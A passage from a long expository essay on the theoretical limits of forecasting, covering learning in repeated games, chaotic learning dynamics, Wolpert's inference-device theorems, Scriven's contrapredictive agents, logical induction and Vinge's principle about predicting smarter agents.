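over all rounds goes to zero, where p is the probability that the player forecasts for an opponent's action and q is the probability with which the opponent really takes it. Players can therefore make occasional bad forecasts and still pass the test. For other games the result is weaker. If every payoff in a game includes a normally distributed random amount, there is some chance that somebody never learns to predict, but that chance could be tiny.

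The theorem depends on three conditions that may not hold outside a game theorist's model. First, the players' payoffs must be private, but a chip firm can learn a good deal about a rival's costs from its accounts, suppliers and former staff. Second, the players must learn only from each other's past actions, which excludes spying and interviews. Third, they must be exactly rational, always taking the better option even when it is better by a billionth of a cent. The theorem also shows only that at least one player fails to predict the other, so it doesn't rule out a contest in which one side predicts well forever and the other never catches up.

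### A grain of truth

Foster and Young joined a dispute that began with a much more hopeful result in Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). In that paper's model, each player starts with beliefs about which strategy the opponent might be using over the whole series of rounds, and updates those beliefs by the rules of probability. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if these beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent is really using, then both eventually predict the future of the game accurately and play a Nash equilibrium.

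The economist John Nachbar objected that this condition is very hard to meet. Foster and Young illustrate the problem with their prize game. Suppose Alice and Bob each believe that the other chooses heads with some fixed but unknown probability, and they consider every value from 0 to 1 possible. Each almost always finds one side of the coin slightly better and plays it for certain, which means heads on some days and tails on others. Neither is using a fixed probability, so each has ruled out the other's real strategy from the start. Adding strategies to their beliefs tends to make the problem worse, because the best response to a larger set of strategies is often a more complicated strategy outside the set.

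For many years, people could meet the condition only in small examples. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a very large set of strategies that meets it. The paper uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions such as "will this program output heads with a probability above 50%?" The programs can use the oracle too, so a program could check which side it is more likely to output and then output the other, making any fixed answer wrong. But a reflective oracle can answer at random when the true probability is exactly the one in the question. If it answers heads half the time and tails half the time, the program outputs each side half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

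With this oracle, players can reason about each other without an endless loop. The set of strategies that Leike and colleagues constructed includes every strategy an ordinary computer program could carry out, as well as the best responses of players who consider every strategy in the set possible. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) corrected and completed the proof for the repeated games that Kalai and Lehrer had studied.

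This doesn't contradict Foster and Young. Their proof needs payoffs that can vary by any real number, so that exact indifference never happens. Wyeth and colleagues allow only payoffs that a program can compute, and the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until two actions are worth exactly the same. Nachbar had also proved that no set of strategies could meet certain reasonable conditions all at once, but his proof doesn't apply to the new set because it breaks one of them. That condition is, roughly, that every randomising strategy in the set has a non-random counterpart that always picks an action the randomising one might well have picked.

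Players who don't know what game they are in can still get stuck in poor strategies. In an example from Leike and colleagues, the first player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the second always plays heads. Each could do better by changing its play, but neither tries because each believes that any departure from the routine would bring zero reward from then on. The players avoid this if they sometimes pick one of their hypotheses at random, in proportion to its current probability, and act on it for a while.

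No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. A program can approximate its answers more and more closely, but nobody can tell when they have become accurate enough to rely on. And in matching pennies, even a player who has learned everything there is to learn knows only that the opponent will play heads with probability 50%, a forecast that is calibrated but uninformative.

### Nearly rational players and outside observers

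Foster and Young's theorem no longer applies if the players are very slightly less than rational. *Learning Hypothesis Testing and Nash Equilibrium* (Young 2002; journal version with Foster, 2003) describes players who each hold a hypothesis about how the opponent is playing, regularly test it against the opponent's recent moves, and replace it when the data make it too improbable. Their choices are always within a small margin ε of the best available. These players are close to equilibrium at least 1 − ε of the time, and everyone whose best choice depends on the opponent learns to predict the opponent to within ε.

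*Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) goes further and describes players who don't know they have an opponent. Each player follows a random routine but occasionally experiments with an action chosen at random. After a period of play, the player checks whether any of these experiments did clearly better than the routine. If one did, the player switches to a new routine, chosen partly at random. Otherwise the player keeps the old one. In any two-player game with finitely many actions, such players eventually spend nearly all their time close to an equilibrium. They find it by luck and stay there for a long time because they have no reason to change.

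Nobody plays exactly like this, and Foster and Young didn't suggest that anybody does. But real firms are more like these players than like the ones in the 2001 theorem, because no firm changes its strategy over a billionth of a cent. So the theorem gives little reason to think that real rivals can't learn each other's tendencies.

Foster and Young also remarked in the 2001 paper that the difficulty applies only to prediction by the players. An outside observer may find regularities in their average behaviour. For example, suppose each player in matching pennies assumes that the opponent will choose heads as often as in the past, and plays the best response. The long-run frequencies then approach the equilibrium, which is half heads and half tails. An observer can forecast that about 500 of the next 1,000 choices will be heads, although the players keep misjudging each other's next move.

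An observer who knew Alice's and Bob's tastes, past play and ways of learning could do better still. In the prize game, players who care only about the current day are never indifferent, so they never toss a coin. Their choices follow entirely from those three things, and the observer could work out every move in advance. Foster and Young wrote of a limit "in principle", but it is a limit on what the players can learn from each other's actions. It doesn't make their behaviour unpredictable to every possible forecaster.

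This advantage can disappear if the observer joins in. The game theorist Ken Binmore, quoted by Fallenstein and colleagues, wrote that a universal computer could predict other machines perfectly, but could not do so and "simultaneously participate in the action of the game". For example, an investment bank that has been studying two trading firms could lose its advantage once it starts to trade against them.

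### From two players to a crowd

With many players, individuals usually become harder to predict, but the total may become easier. The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the best-known example in 1994. One hundred people like to spend Thursday evening at El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, but only if no more than 60 of them go. They decide at the same time, without talking to each other. Arthur argued that no forecast of attendance could be correct if everybody shared it: "If all believe few will go, all will go", and if all expect a crowd, nobody will. He concluded that people would have to use different rules of thumb and keep revising them. In his computer simulations, attendance varied from week to week but averaged about 60.

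Böhm (2015), in *The El Farol Problem Revisited*, replied that accurate forecasts do exist and that Arthur's players were looking for them among the wrong kinds of rule. If exactly 60 people go, nobody regrets their choice, because the bar isn't too crowded but would have been with one more person. A constant forecast of about 60 can therefore be correct to within one person. But this forecast makes everyone indifferent between going and staying at home, so it can't by itself bring about the right split. Böhm shows that the forecast is consistent with what people do, but not that they would end up doing it.

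The forecast of 60 also doesn't identify who will be at the bar. There are about 10²⁸ ways to choose 60 people out of 100, and each is an equilibrium. An observer can be nearly certain of the attendance without knowing whether a given person will be there. Böhm points out that if people dislike sitting in an empty bar, it is also an equilibrium for everyone to stay at home. Both 0 and 60 would then be stable, so even the total would have no single correct forecast.

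Game theory often can't determine which of several equilibria people will reach. Drivers could all keep left or all keep right, and the rules of the game give no reason to expect one rather than the other. Something outside the game, such as history, custom or a public announcement, usually decides it. A forecaster who knows that people in Britain drive on the left can predict that they will do so tomorrow without a theory of equilibrium. In a situation without any such history, the forecaster has much less evidence.

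Even when there is only one equilibrium, finding it may take too much computation, since the general problem is PPAD-hard. Size alone can also make a game hard to solve. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) contrasts noughts and crosses, a game with 765 possible positions that children soon learn to play perfectly, with chess, which has roughly 10⁴⁷ positions and which nobody has solved.

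This hardness is less of an obstacle to forecasting than it may seem. If a superintelligence can't compute the equilibrium of a market, the firms in that market can't either. They must be doing something simpler, such as matching a competitor's price or adding 10% to last year's budget, and a forecaster can try to predict that. The hardness results are mainly a reason not to assume that people are already in equilibrium.

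### Learning that never settles

People who don't calculate an equilibrium might still reach one by trial and error, but they can also fail to, even in rock-paper-scissors. In 2002 Sato, Akiyama and Farmer simulated two players who gradually shifted towards the moves that had been working. The players' strategies could wander chaotically for ever, and tiny differences at the start then led to quite different sequences later.

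Galla and Farmer looked at whether this was typical of larger games. They generated two-player games at random, with 50 possible moves for each player, and gave each player a simple way to learn. Every move has a score Q. After each round, the player updates it:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + the average payoff from that move against the opponent's current strategy

The number α measures how fast the player forgets. The player then chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the move's score, so higher-scoring moves are more likely. With β at 0.01, as in many of the simulations, a move that scores 100 points more than another is about 2.7 times as likely.

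Each player's 50 probabilities must add up to one, which leaves 49 that can vary freely, or 98 for the pair. In some games these 98 numbers settled, in others they cycled, and in many they moved chaotically. A move could have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² for a long time and then suddenly become one of the most likely choices. Play tended to settle when one player's gain was the other's loss and both forgot quickly, and to be chaotic when their payoffs were unrelated and both had long memories.

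If the chaos is simple enough, an observer can still make predictions by finding an earlier moment that resembles the present one and checking what happened next. But when dozens of quantities vary at once, close matches are so rare that no reasonable amount of data would contain enough. Galla and Farmer therefore conjectured that some games are "inherently unlearnable", because any method of learning from past play would end in the same kind of chaos. They didn't prove this, and they tested only one family of learning rules. Experiments with human players suggest that people learn at rates near or inside the chaotic range, but most of those experiments used much smaller games.

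Forecasting gets harder as the number of players grows. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model and found that the range of conditions in which play settles shrinks towards nothing as players are added. They also found that competitive games, where players' interests conflict, tend to produce cycles or chaos, while cooperative games, where interests align, tend to have many resting points. Forecasters of a cooperative game therefore mostly face the same problem as in the example of the empty and the full bar. They may not know where play will settle, but once it has settled they can expect it to stay there.

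Faster learning and better foresight can also make a group less stable. In a model from *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, behaviour settles when people adjust slowly and becomes unstable or chaotic as they adjust faster. In simulations from *Collective motion of predictive swarms*, agents competed for a resource while trying to predict what would happen to it. Even a little foresight made the group unlikely to settle. A few predictors did well among many agents who didn't predict, but when every agent predicted, each got less of the resource as their foresight increased. If this holds for real markets, giving every trader a better forecasting system could make prices harder to forecast, though the first trader to get one would have an advantage.

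All these models use random payoffs or very simple agents and leave out most of what keeps a society steady, such as laws, contracts and habits. They show that ordinary learning can make behaviour unpredictable without any outside shock, but not how much of a real economy's unpredictability comes from learning.

### The two chip firms and the minister

Return to the two firms that are thinking of making the new chip. Suppose that the licence is certain and that the market is big enough for only one of them. The figures are profits in billions, with Firm A's first:

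| | Firm B builds | Firm B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A builds | −5, −5 | 10, 0 |
| Firm A waits | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

This game has three equilibria. In one, only Firm A builds, and in another, only Firm B does. In the third, each builds with probability 2/3, so that building and waiting both have an expected profit of zero. Both firms then build with probability 4/9, exactly one builds with probability 4/9, and neither builds with probability 1/9.

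A forecaster who doesn't know which equilibrium the firms will reach can still make a good forecast that at least one factory will make the chip. That is certain in the first two equilibria and has a probability of 89% in the third. A forecast that Firm A will make the chip may be little better than a guess, but anyone who only needs to know whether the chip will be on sale doesn't need to know which firm will make it.

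The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that private information can produce the same pattern even if neither firm chooses at random. Each firm knows its own costs a little better than its rival does and builds if they are low enough, so its choice looks random to everyone else. The 2/3 then measures what outsiders don't know about the firms. Someone who had seen both firms' accounts and internal emails could replace it with a number close to 0 or 1. Much of the error that seems irreducible in forecasting a contest like this would therefore shrink with better data, unlike the error in forecasting a fair coin.

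The minister adds another difficulty. Suppose the minister won't spend political effort on a licence unless a firm has started to build, and neither firm will start unless it expects a licence. There are then two equilibria, one in which nothing happens and another in which one firm builds and the minister grants the licence. The actors themselves may not know which they are heading for. The forecasting group's published 70% could lead them to the second, because it gives each of them a reason to expect the others to act.

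Foster and Young's theorem is about what players learn over endless rounds, so it has little bearing on the decision to build, which each firm makes once. The chaotic learning models are more relevant if both firms do build, because they will then adjust prices, discounts and advertising every week in response to each other, with thousands of options and long records of past results. The price in a given week three years from now may be impossible to forecast with any precision, even if it is fairly clear that competition will keep prices below what a single firm would have charged.

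### Commitments and readable code

Unlike Holmes, who should keep his station secret, Firm A benefits from convincing Firm B that it is going to build. If Firm A publicly signs a contract for a factory that it can't cancel, Firm B will lose 5 billion by building and nothing by waiting. Firm B therefore waits, so only one of the three equilibria remains, and anybody can predict it. The minister could similarly pass a rule that every chip meeting a published safety standard gets a licence. The firms would then only have to predict whether their chip will meet the standard.

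Binding commitments make actors easier to predict, so actors make them when they gain from being predictable. Actors often do gain from this, which is one reason so much of social life follows laws, contracts and timetables. But in a pure contest, such as matching pennies or a surprise attack, a player who commits loses, so we should expect both sides to hide their plans.

Computer programs could go further, because they can show each other their code. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Moshe Tennenholtz described in 2004 how programs can escape this. A program can be written to cooperate if its opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise cheat. Two copies of this program cooperate, and neither owner can gain by switching to a different one, since the other copy would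 then cheat. Anyone who has read the code can predict the result. Each program only compares the two texts and never runs the other, so they don't get stuck in an endless loop of simulating each other.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, argue that AI agents may not need to see each other's code. Many agents could be copies of the same underlying model, and each copy can treat its own likely choice as evidence about what the others will do. Under ordinary game theory, which treats the players' choices as independent, even two identical copies should cheat in the prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues' agents also predict their own actions, and two copies can cooperate because each expects the other to choose as it does. In the most general version of the theory, which again relies on reflective oracles, the agents' predictions of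 one another are fully consistent.

That version describes ideal agents that nobody could build, but the point also applies to real systems. A thousand copies of one model, working for different firms, may be much easier to predict than a thousand different managers, because testing one copy can show how the others are likely to behave. But copies playing matching pennies against each other would still have a reason to randomise.

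## A forecaster inside the world it forecasts

Binmore's point about universal computers matters for any real forecaster, because every real forecaster is part of the world it forecasts. A complete forecast would have to include the forecaster and the effects of its own actions. This kind of self-reference can lead to contradictions in logic, as in "this sentence is false". Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, used similar self-reference to prove that every forecaster must fail on some question.

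### A question about one's own answer

Wolpert's proofs cover any forecaster, whether a person, a computer or a person using a computer. He calls them all inference devices. In a simpler version of the theory, Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, starts from the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. Two functions of the history describe a device:

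- The setup function, X, gives the state in which the device starts, including the question put to it.
- The conclusion function, Y, gives its answer, which must be yes or no.

Both depend on the history because the device is part of the world, so asking it a question and getting an answer are events like any others.

Suppose the government can grant, refuse or postpone the chip licence. A device infers the decision if, for each of these three possibilities, some setup guarantees a correct yes-or-no answer to the question "will the government do this?" The answer must be correct in every possible history with that setup.

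The definition is otherwise loose. A device's correct answers count even if they are accidental or come after the event.

The first theorem is that every device fails to infer something. The proof is to ask the device whether its own answer will be "no". If it answers "yes", it is wrong because its answer was not "no", and if it answers "no", it is wrong because its answer was "no". Changing the device's setup doesn't help, since every setup leads to one of these two answers.

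The same trick works with a question about the outside world. A lamp can be set to light at noon if the device answers "no" at eleven, and to stay dark if it answers "yes". If the question at eleven is whether the lamp will be on at noon, either answer will be wrong.

We could build a second device that monitors the first and correctly predicts the lamp. But we can't cover every question by adding more devices and a system that chooses among their answers. As Wolpert points out, the whole collection is then a single device with a single final answer, and it can't correctly answer every question about that answer.

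More computing power doesn't help, because a faster device still has to answer yes or no, and either answer will be wrong. Wolpert allows devices that can solve problems no ordinary computer could, and even devices whose input already contains the future value they must predict. Even in a deterministic universe with finitely many states and no chaos, the laws would fix both the state of the lamp and the device's wrong answer about it. New physics, such as faster-than-light signals, would change which histories are possible, but the device's answer would be wrong in all of them.

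### What the first theorem leaves possible

The theorem applies to human experts as well as machines, yet some experts are still very good. It means that no forecaster can be guaranteed to answer every question correctly, but one that fails on the lamp could still be right about every election, harvest and licence. Wolpert wrote that the results show Laplace to be wrong only "in a limited sense".

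By the theorem, each device has some question it cannot answer, but another device may be able to answer that question, as with the lamp. The theorem therefore doesn't identify anything that is unpredictable in principle. Wolpert also proves that if the possible histories can be numbered one by one, then some device infers any given variable with at least three possible values. This guarantee is weak because the definition of inference is easy to satisfy, but it shows that the theorem is about the relation between a forecaster and a question.

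A forecaster can also predict a great deal about itself. An autopilot, for example, can predict an aircraft's path while allowing for the corrections it will make because of the prediction. Some earlier writers had claimed that a prediction about one's own future can't allow for the effect of learning it, but Wolpert replies that engineers routinely refute this with adaptive control systems like the autopilot, which adjust themselves as they run.

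MacIntyre was right that an agent can't foresee a choice it is still making, but once the agent has decided, it can predict what it will do. A superintelligence that decides to buy a factory next month can predict that it will buy one, and then do so. Knowing the forecast gives it no reason to act differently, so the forecast is a fixed point. Popper's argument that nobody can predict their own future discoveries is separate, because an agent can't decide what it will discover.

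### Probabilities for one's own future beliefs

Wolpert's devices have to answer yes or no, but most forecasters can give a probability. To see whether this helps, we need to separate two kinds of uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) explains the difference with a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of its output because we don't know its input, which might depend on a coin toss we didn't see. Or we may know the input but not have had time to work out the result, for example if the program checks whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. We can resolve the first kind of uncertainty only by observing the world, but we can resolve the second just by thinking.

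Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about a digit that arithmetic determines. If the digit is a 7, this follows from the rules of arithmetic, and anything that follows from a statement must be at least as probable as the statement. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. No reasoner with finite computing power could manage this. A superintelligence with a full copy of its own code might still not know what it would conclude next week, because it would not yet have done the thinking.

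Garrabrant and colleagues designed an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that can handle this. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs will output, and revises them every day while a slower process produces proofs. The probabilities can be treated as prices, so if the algorithm gives a statement 70%, anyone can buy or sell for 70 cents a share that will pay a dollar if the statement is true. The algorithm sets its prices so that no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

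This one requirement forces the algorithm to learn. If its prices ignored a pattern that a fast program could detect, a trader could profit from the pattern forever. If nobody has a quick way to predict the distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" must settle near 10 cents, because a trader could exploit any other price. To set the prices, the algorithm works out how traders would respond to them and looks for an approximate fixed point, which exists by the same Brouwer theorem that applied to published forecasts.

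Because the algorithm is a program, it can assign probabilities to statements about its own beliefs. One such statement is "on day n, the algorithm will give this sentence a probability below 80%". If the probability is below 80%, the sentence is true and the probability looks too low; if it is 80% or more, the sentence is false and the probability looks too high. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that when the algorithm faces one such sentence for each day, its probabilities converge on 80%. They end up so close to 80% that no fast trader can predict whether a given one will fall just above or just below.

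The algorithm avoids the paradox, but it gives almost the same probability to every sentence in the series. Like the randomised forecasts for the weak banks, these probabilities are calibrated but don't help to distinguish the true sentences from the false ones.

A logical inductor also learns not to expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. If it can foresee that it will assign a statement a probability of 90% tomorrow, it moves to about 90% today. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain why this is not the same as trusting its future self. A reasoner might assign a statement a probability of 50% and expect to discover tomorrow whether it is true, but then to believe the opposite. The average of its possible beliefs tomorrow is still 50%, but it has good reason to distrust them.

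"Logical Induction" therefore proves a stronger result, which is roughly that if a logical inductor learns it will later assign a statement a probability above 95%, it assigns the statement at least 95% now. Suppose a superintelligence starts a week-long simulation of the chip market to find out whether the simulated price will end above $100. If it somehow learned that in a few days it would be more than 95% sure the price would end above $100, it should become at least 95% sure immediately.

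Paradoxical sentences are an exception. If a reasoner knew today exactly what probability it would assign tomorrow, it could work out whether a sentence about that probability was true, and so do better than its future self. The theorem allows for this by making the reasoner's knowledge of its future probabilities slightly imprecise.

These results hold in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". The algorithm also applies only to what follows from known rules, so on its own it couldn't forecast what a minister will do. But it shows that a reasoner can have coherent beliefs about its own future thinking.

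### Two forecasters who forecast each other

Now suppose there are two superintelligences, Alice and Bob. At ten o'clock an operator asks Alice, "Will Bob answer yes?" and asks Bob, "Will Alice answer no?" Each must answer by eleven. There are only four possibilities:

| Alice's answer | Bob's answer | Who is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Bob, because Alice did not answer no |
| Yes | No | Alice, because Bob did not answer yes |
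| No | Yes | Alice, because Bob did answer yes |
| No | No | Bob, because Alice did answer no |

Either Alice or Bob is always wrong because, as in matching pennies, Alice needs the two answers to match and Bob needs them to differ. Wolpert's second theorem follows from this. It says that two devices can't both infer each other if they can be set up independently, meaning that any setup of one is compatible with any setup of the other.

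The proof fails without this condition. If the operator always had to ask both of them "Will the other answer yes?", nobody could ask the pair of questions that clash, and they could both say yes and be right every time.

In any group of devices that can all be set up independently, at most one can infer all the others, because two such devices would have to infer each other, which is impossible. Wolpert also shows that if one device infers another, the second must fail to infer at least three different yes-or-no facts, unless the two devices always give the same answer or always give opposite ones. The theorem is therefore consistent with a superintelligence that could infer the answers of every person on Earth while none of them could infer its answers.

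### How accurate both can be

The second theorem, like the first, is about guarantees. To cover the case where high accuracy is enough, Wolpert adds probabilities and measures a device's accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than guessing between yes and no. This accuracy is an average over the possible questions about the other device.

Suppose the operator tosses a separate fair coin for each superintelligence, Alice and Bob, to decide whether to ask "Will the other answer yes?" or "Will the other answer no?" Half the time they get the same question, and both can be right. The rest of the time they get different questions, and one of them must be wrong. If each is wrong in half of those cases, each is right 75% of the time. That is an accuracy of 0.5, on a scale where being right half the time scores 0 and always being right scores 1. If Alice is always right,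 Bob is right only half the time, so his accuracy is 0.

Wolpert proved that with two independent, equally likely setups for each device, the product of the two accuracies can't exceed 1/4. Two devices that are each 50% accurate reach this limit. The theorem limits the devices' accuracies, although the paper's introduction describes it as a limit on their probabilities of error. Wolpert compares the result to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in quantum physics, which also limits a product of two quantities, but the two are similar only in mathematical form.

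The limit almost disappears when clashing questions are rare. In Wolpert's example, two devices can come as close as we like to inferring each other perfectly, even though any combination of their setups remains possible. With one choice of numbers, each device gets the question "Will the other answer no?" 4% of the time and always answers it correctly. It answers the more common question correctly about 98% of the time.

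How well two superintelligences could predict each other would therefore depend on how often one could gain by being wrong about the other, or by making the other wrong about it. This might seldom happen if they were trading with each other, but might happen constantly if they were fighting.

### An agent that does the opposite

The operator's questions are artificial, but some people do want to prove forecasts of their behaviour wrong. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) calls such a person a contrapredictive and argues that nobody could predict one, even by keeping the forecast secret.

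Imagine a firm that must choose one of five cities for a new factory, and a rival who wants to know which. Scriven's argument needs three conditions:

- The firm chooses rationally among options that are all open to it.
- It gains more from surprising the rival than it could lose by picking the worst city instead of the best.
- It knows everything the rival knows about it, and can work out in time what those facts imply.

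Suppose the rival's information correctly implies that the firm will choose Leeds. The firm has the same information, so it can work out that the rival expects Leeds, and it chooses another city. The prediction is then false, which contradicts the assumption. So the information can't imply any correct prediction of the firm's choice. If the rival learns something new, the firm learns it too, and the same argument applies.

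Scriven replied to several objections. An outsider who knows that the rival expects Leeds can predict only that the firm will avoid Leeds, which leaves four cities. If the firm also wants to surprise the outsider and knows what the outsider knows, it can avoid the city the outsider predicts too, as long as there are more cities than forecasters. Forecasting percentages doesn't help, because a firm that makes many such choices can falsify a forecast that it will pick Leeds 40% of the time. It is also easy to program a computer to do the opposite of what someone predicts, so the argument doesn't depend on a mysterious human freedom.

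Scriven concluded that determinism does not imply predictability. We might be able to explain afterwards exactly why the firm chose Bristol, even though no one with the rival's information could have predicted the choice.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that this argument tacitly assumes both the rival and the firm can finish their calculations. The rival must finish for there to be a prediction to avoid, and the firm must finish to discover what that prediction is. But each calculation depends on the other, because the rival is trying to predict a firm that is itself trying to work out the rival's prediction.

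Suppose it takes one more step to predict a calculation than to carry it out. If the firm has time for 1,000 steps, the rival needs 1,001 to predict what the firm will do. The firm would then need 1,002 to work out the rival's prediction, and if it had that many, the rival would need 1,003. However many steps each side has, at least one of them fails to finish. The rival's secret prediction succeeds if only the rival finishes, but if the rival doesn't finish, it has to guess.

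For any given forecaster there could be an agent able to escape it, but for any given agent there could also be a forecaster able to predict it. Scriven's argument needed a single agent who could escape every possible forecaster. Lewis and Richardson considered rescuing the argument by letting the agent calculate for as long as it likes before choosing. But if the forecaster may do the same, neither ever stops, like two programs trying to simulate each other, and endless calculation isn't possible even in principle.

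According to the reply, the supposed limit on all prediction depends on the forecaster's resources relative to its target's. A superintelligence could probably finish its calculations about a human firm long before the firm could duplicate them. Scriven's argument also doesn't apply if the forecaster has information that its target lacks. He accepted that such a forecaster can succeed until the target learns its secret. He advised it to save secret information for when the gain would be very large, because acting on a prediction may reveal that the forecaster has made one.

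An agent doesn't need any computing power to learn the prediction if the forecaster reveals it. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) considers what would happen if Laplace's intellect had to reveal its forecast to a device built to do the opposite of whatever was forecast. The lamp above is such a device, and the intellect could not reveal a correct forecast to it. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, replies that this proves only the obvious fact that nobody can make a prediction while acting to disprove it. A forecaster can avoid the problem by keeping quiet, as with the weak banks.

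### Forecasting something smarter

People trying to forecast a world that contains a superintelligence are worse off than the rival in this example, because they have less computing power than the agent they want to predict. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into a version of this problem when he proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his recollection of the rejection letter from the editor John Campbell: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

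Vinge's principle is a more careful statement of the idea. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Arbital was an online encyclopedia that covered mathematics and AI safety, and its usual illustration was a chess program. But the argument works just as well for a program that plans delivery routes. Suppose the program must find a short route through 50 towns, and all the distances are public:

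1. If you could predict every stop on the program's route before it announced them, you could drive the same route yourself.
2. You would then be as good at planning this journey as the program.
3. So if the program is better at it than you are, there must be stops that you can't predict.

There are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders for visiting 50 towns, but only six for visiting three. Anyone can find the best of those six, so the program's choice is easy to predict. This is why the principle excludes domains where people can already play perfectly.

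It also assumes that the person has no machine to help. Someone with a copy of the program could run it on the same map and predict the route exactly. A reader commented on the Arbital page that a person could in theory do the program's calculations on paper. This is true but rarely useful, because a person who performs one operation per second would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of work by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second.

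Vinge's principle is therefore about what a particular forecaster can't predict in practice. A route that you can't predict may be obvious to a more capable planner. The principle doesn't limit how well a more capable agent can predict a less capable one, so it gives no reason to think that a superintelligence would find people hard to predict.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) makes a stronger claim and presents it as a theorem. It holds that a superintelligence is unpredictable, meaning that we cannot "precisely and consistently predict" its specific actions, even if we know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

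The proof has two weaknesses. It refutes only the assumption that someone can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, so people might still predict 99% of them. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can still beat chance. The proof also assumes that anyone who can predict a decision is as smart as whoever makes it. But a person who needs a year and a large computer to work out what a superintelligence decided in a second hasn't matched its intelligence. The proof therefore doesn't rule out predictions that people make slowly or with another AI's help.

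Yampolskiy also appeals to theorems in computer science, including Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for determining whether an arbitrary program will behave in a particular way. But a method that fails for some programs may work for many others. For instance, no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop, yet Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if a fast procedure generates a series of programs that all stop, a logical inductor learns to expect them to stop. If none of the programs ever stops, it learns not to expect them to stop within any length of time that a program could calculate.

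Yampolskiy concludes from AI's unpredictability that completely safe AI will always be impossible, though safer AI is achievable. This follows only if we can't establish that an AI is safe without knowing exactly what it will do, which is doubtful in simple cases. If a route planner can only print a list of towns, we may be able to show that its routes won't exceed a fuel limit by checking each route's length before a driver sets off. Nobody has a comparable check for a superintelligence acting freely in the world.

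### Missing facts and missing calculations

The route planner also shows how someone can know all the relevant facts and still be unable to predict. You have the map, the distances and the program's goal, and lack only the result of a calculation. This is the same kind of uncertainty as not knowing a distant digit of π, and looking at the map again won't reduce it. A person forecasting a superintelligence would usually be missing both facts and calculations, since the system might know facts that the person doesn't and would also have worked out more of their consequences.

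When a forecaster hasn't done every calculation, its forecasts for single steps may not match its forecast for the whole. Suppose you have no idea which of the 50 towns the planner will visit first, so you give each a probability of 2%. A second machine picks its stops at random, using whatever probabilities you would give for the planner's next stop at each point. Your forecast for the next stop is always the same for both machines, but you expect the planner to find a short route and the random machine to take a longer one.

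LessWrong attributes a similar contrast in chess to the forecaster's limited ability to work out consequences. If you had done all the calculations, you would know which routes were short and which of them the planner would choose. Since you haven't, you rely on a general belief that the planner is good at its job. If the planner makes a stop you thought unlikely, you infer that it has found something you missed, whereas you would put the same stop by the random machine down to bad luck.

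So as a system becomes more capable, people can become less sure of its actions but more sure of the result. This depends on knowing its goal. If you didn't know whether the planner was meant to find a short route or a scenic one, you could infer much less from its skill about how long the journey would be.

We can sometimes predict things about a more capable agent without knowing its goals. An example from LessWrong is an alien machine with superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently, even without knowing what the electricity is for. Yampolskiy quotes other suggestions. For example, Michael Nielsen suggested that the laws of physics rule out some futures, and Nick Bostrom suggested that competing superintelligences would behave in some of the ways economists expect of rational agents. Bostrom also thought that a superintelligence might rearrange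 the world to suit its values, so anyone who knew those values could roughly predict the outcome.

The better people understand a domain, the more such predictions can be trusted. Chemists know enough to be confident that no intelligence will turn lead into gold by chemical reactions. But human psychology is complicated and only partly understood, and people have often been surprised by newly discovered ways to exploit it, as a passage that Yampolskiy quotes from Arbital points out. Someone who used a list of known persuasion methods to predict how a superintelligence would influence a minister could therefore be wrong about both the method it used and what the minister did.

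## Technologies that have not been invented

A list of known persuasion methods leaves out methods nobody has discovered yet. Anyone forecasting decades ahead has the same problem with everything people might invent, from drugs to weapons. The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought this problem made it impossible for any forecaster to predict the future of human societies.

### Popper's argument

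In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked theories, Marxism above all, that claim to have found laws of history and to know from them what must come next. He called such theories historicist. By his own account, his earlier arguments had shown only that historicism was a poor method. In the preface he claimed to have now refuted it "for strictly logical reasons", in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
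2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. We therefore cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of history that supports predictions in the way theoretical physics does.
5. Historicism aims at such a theory, so it collapses.

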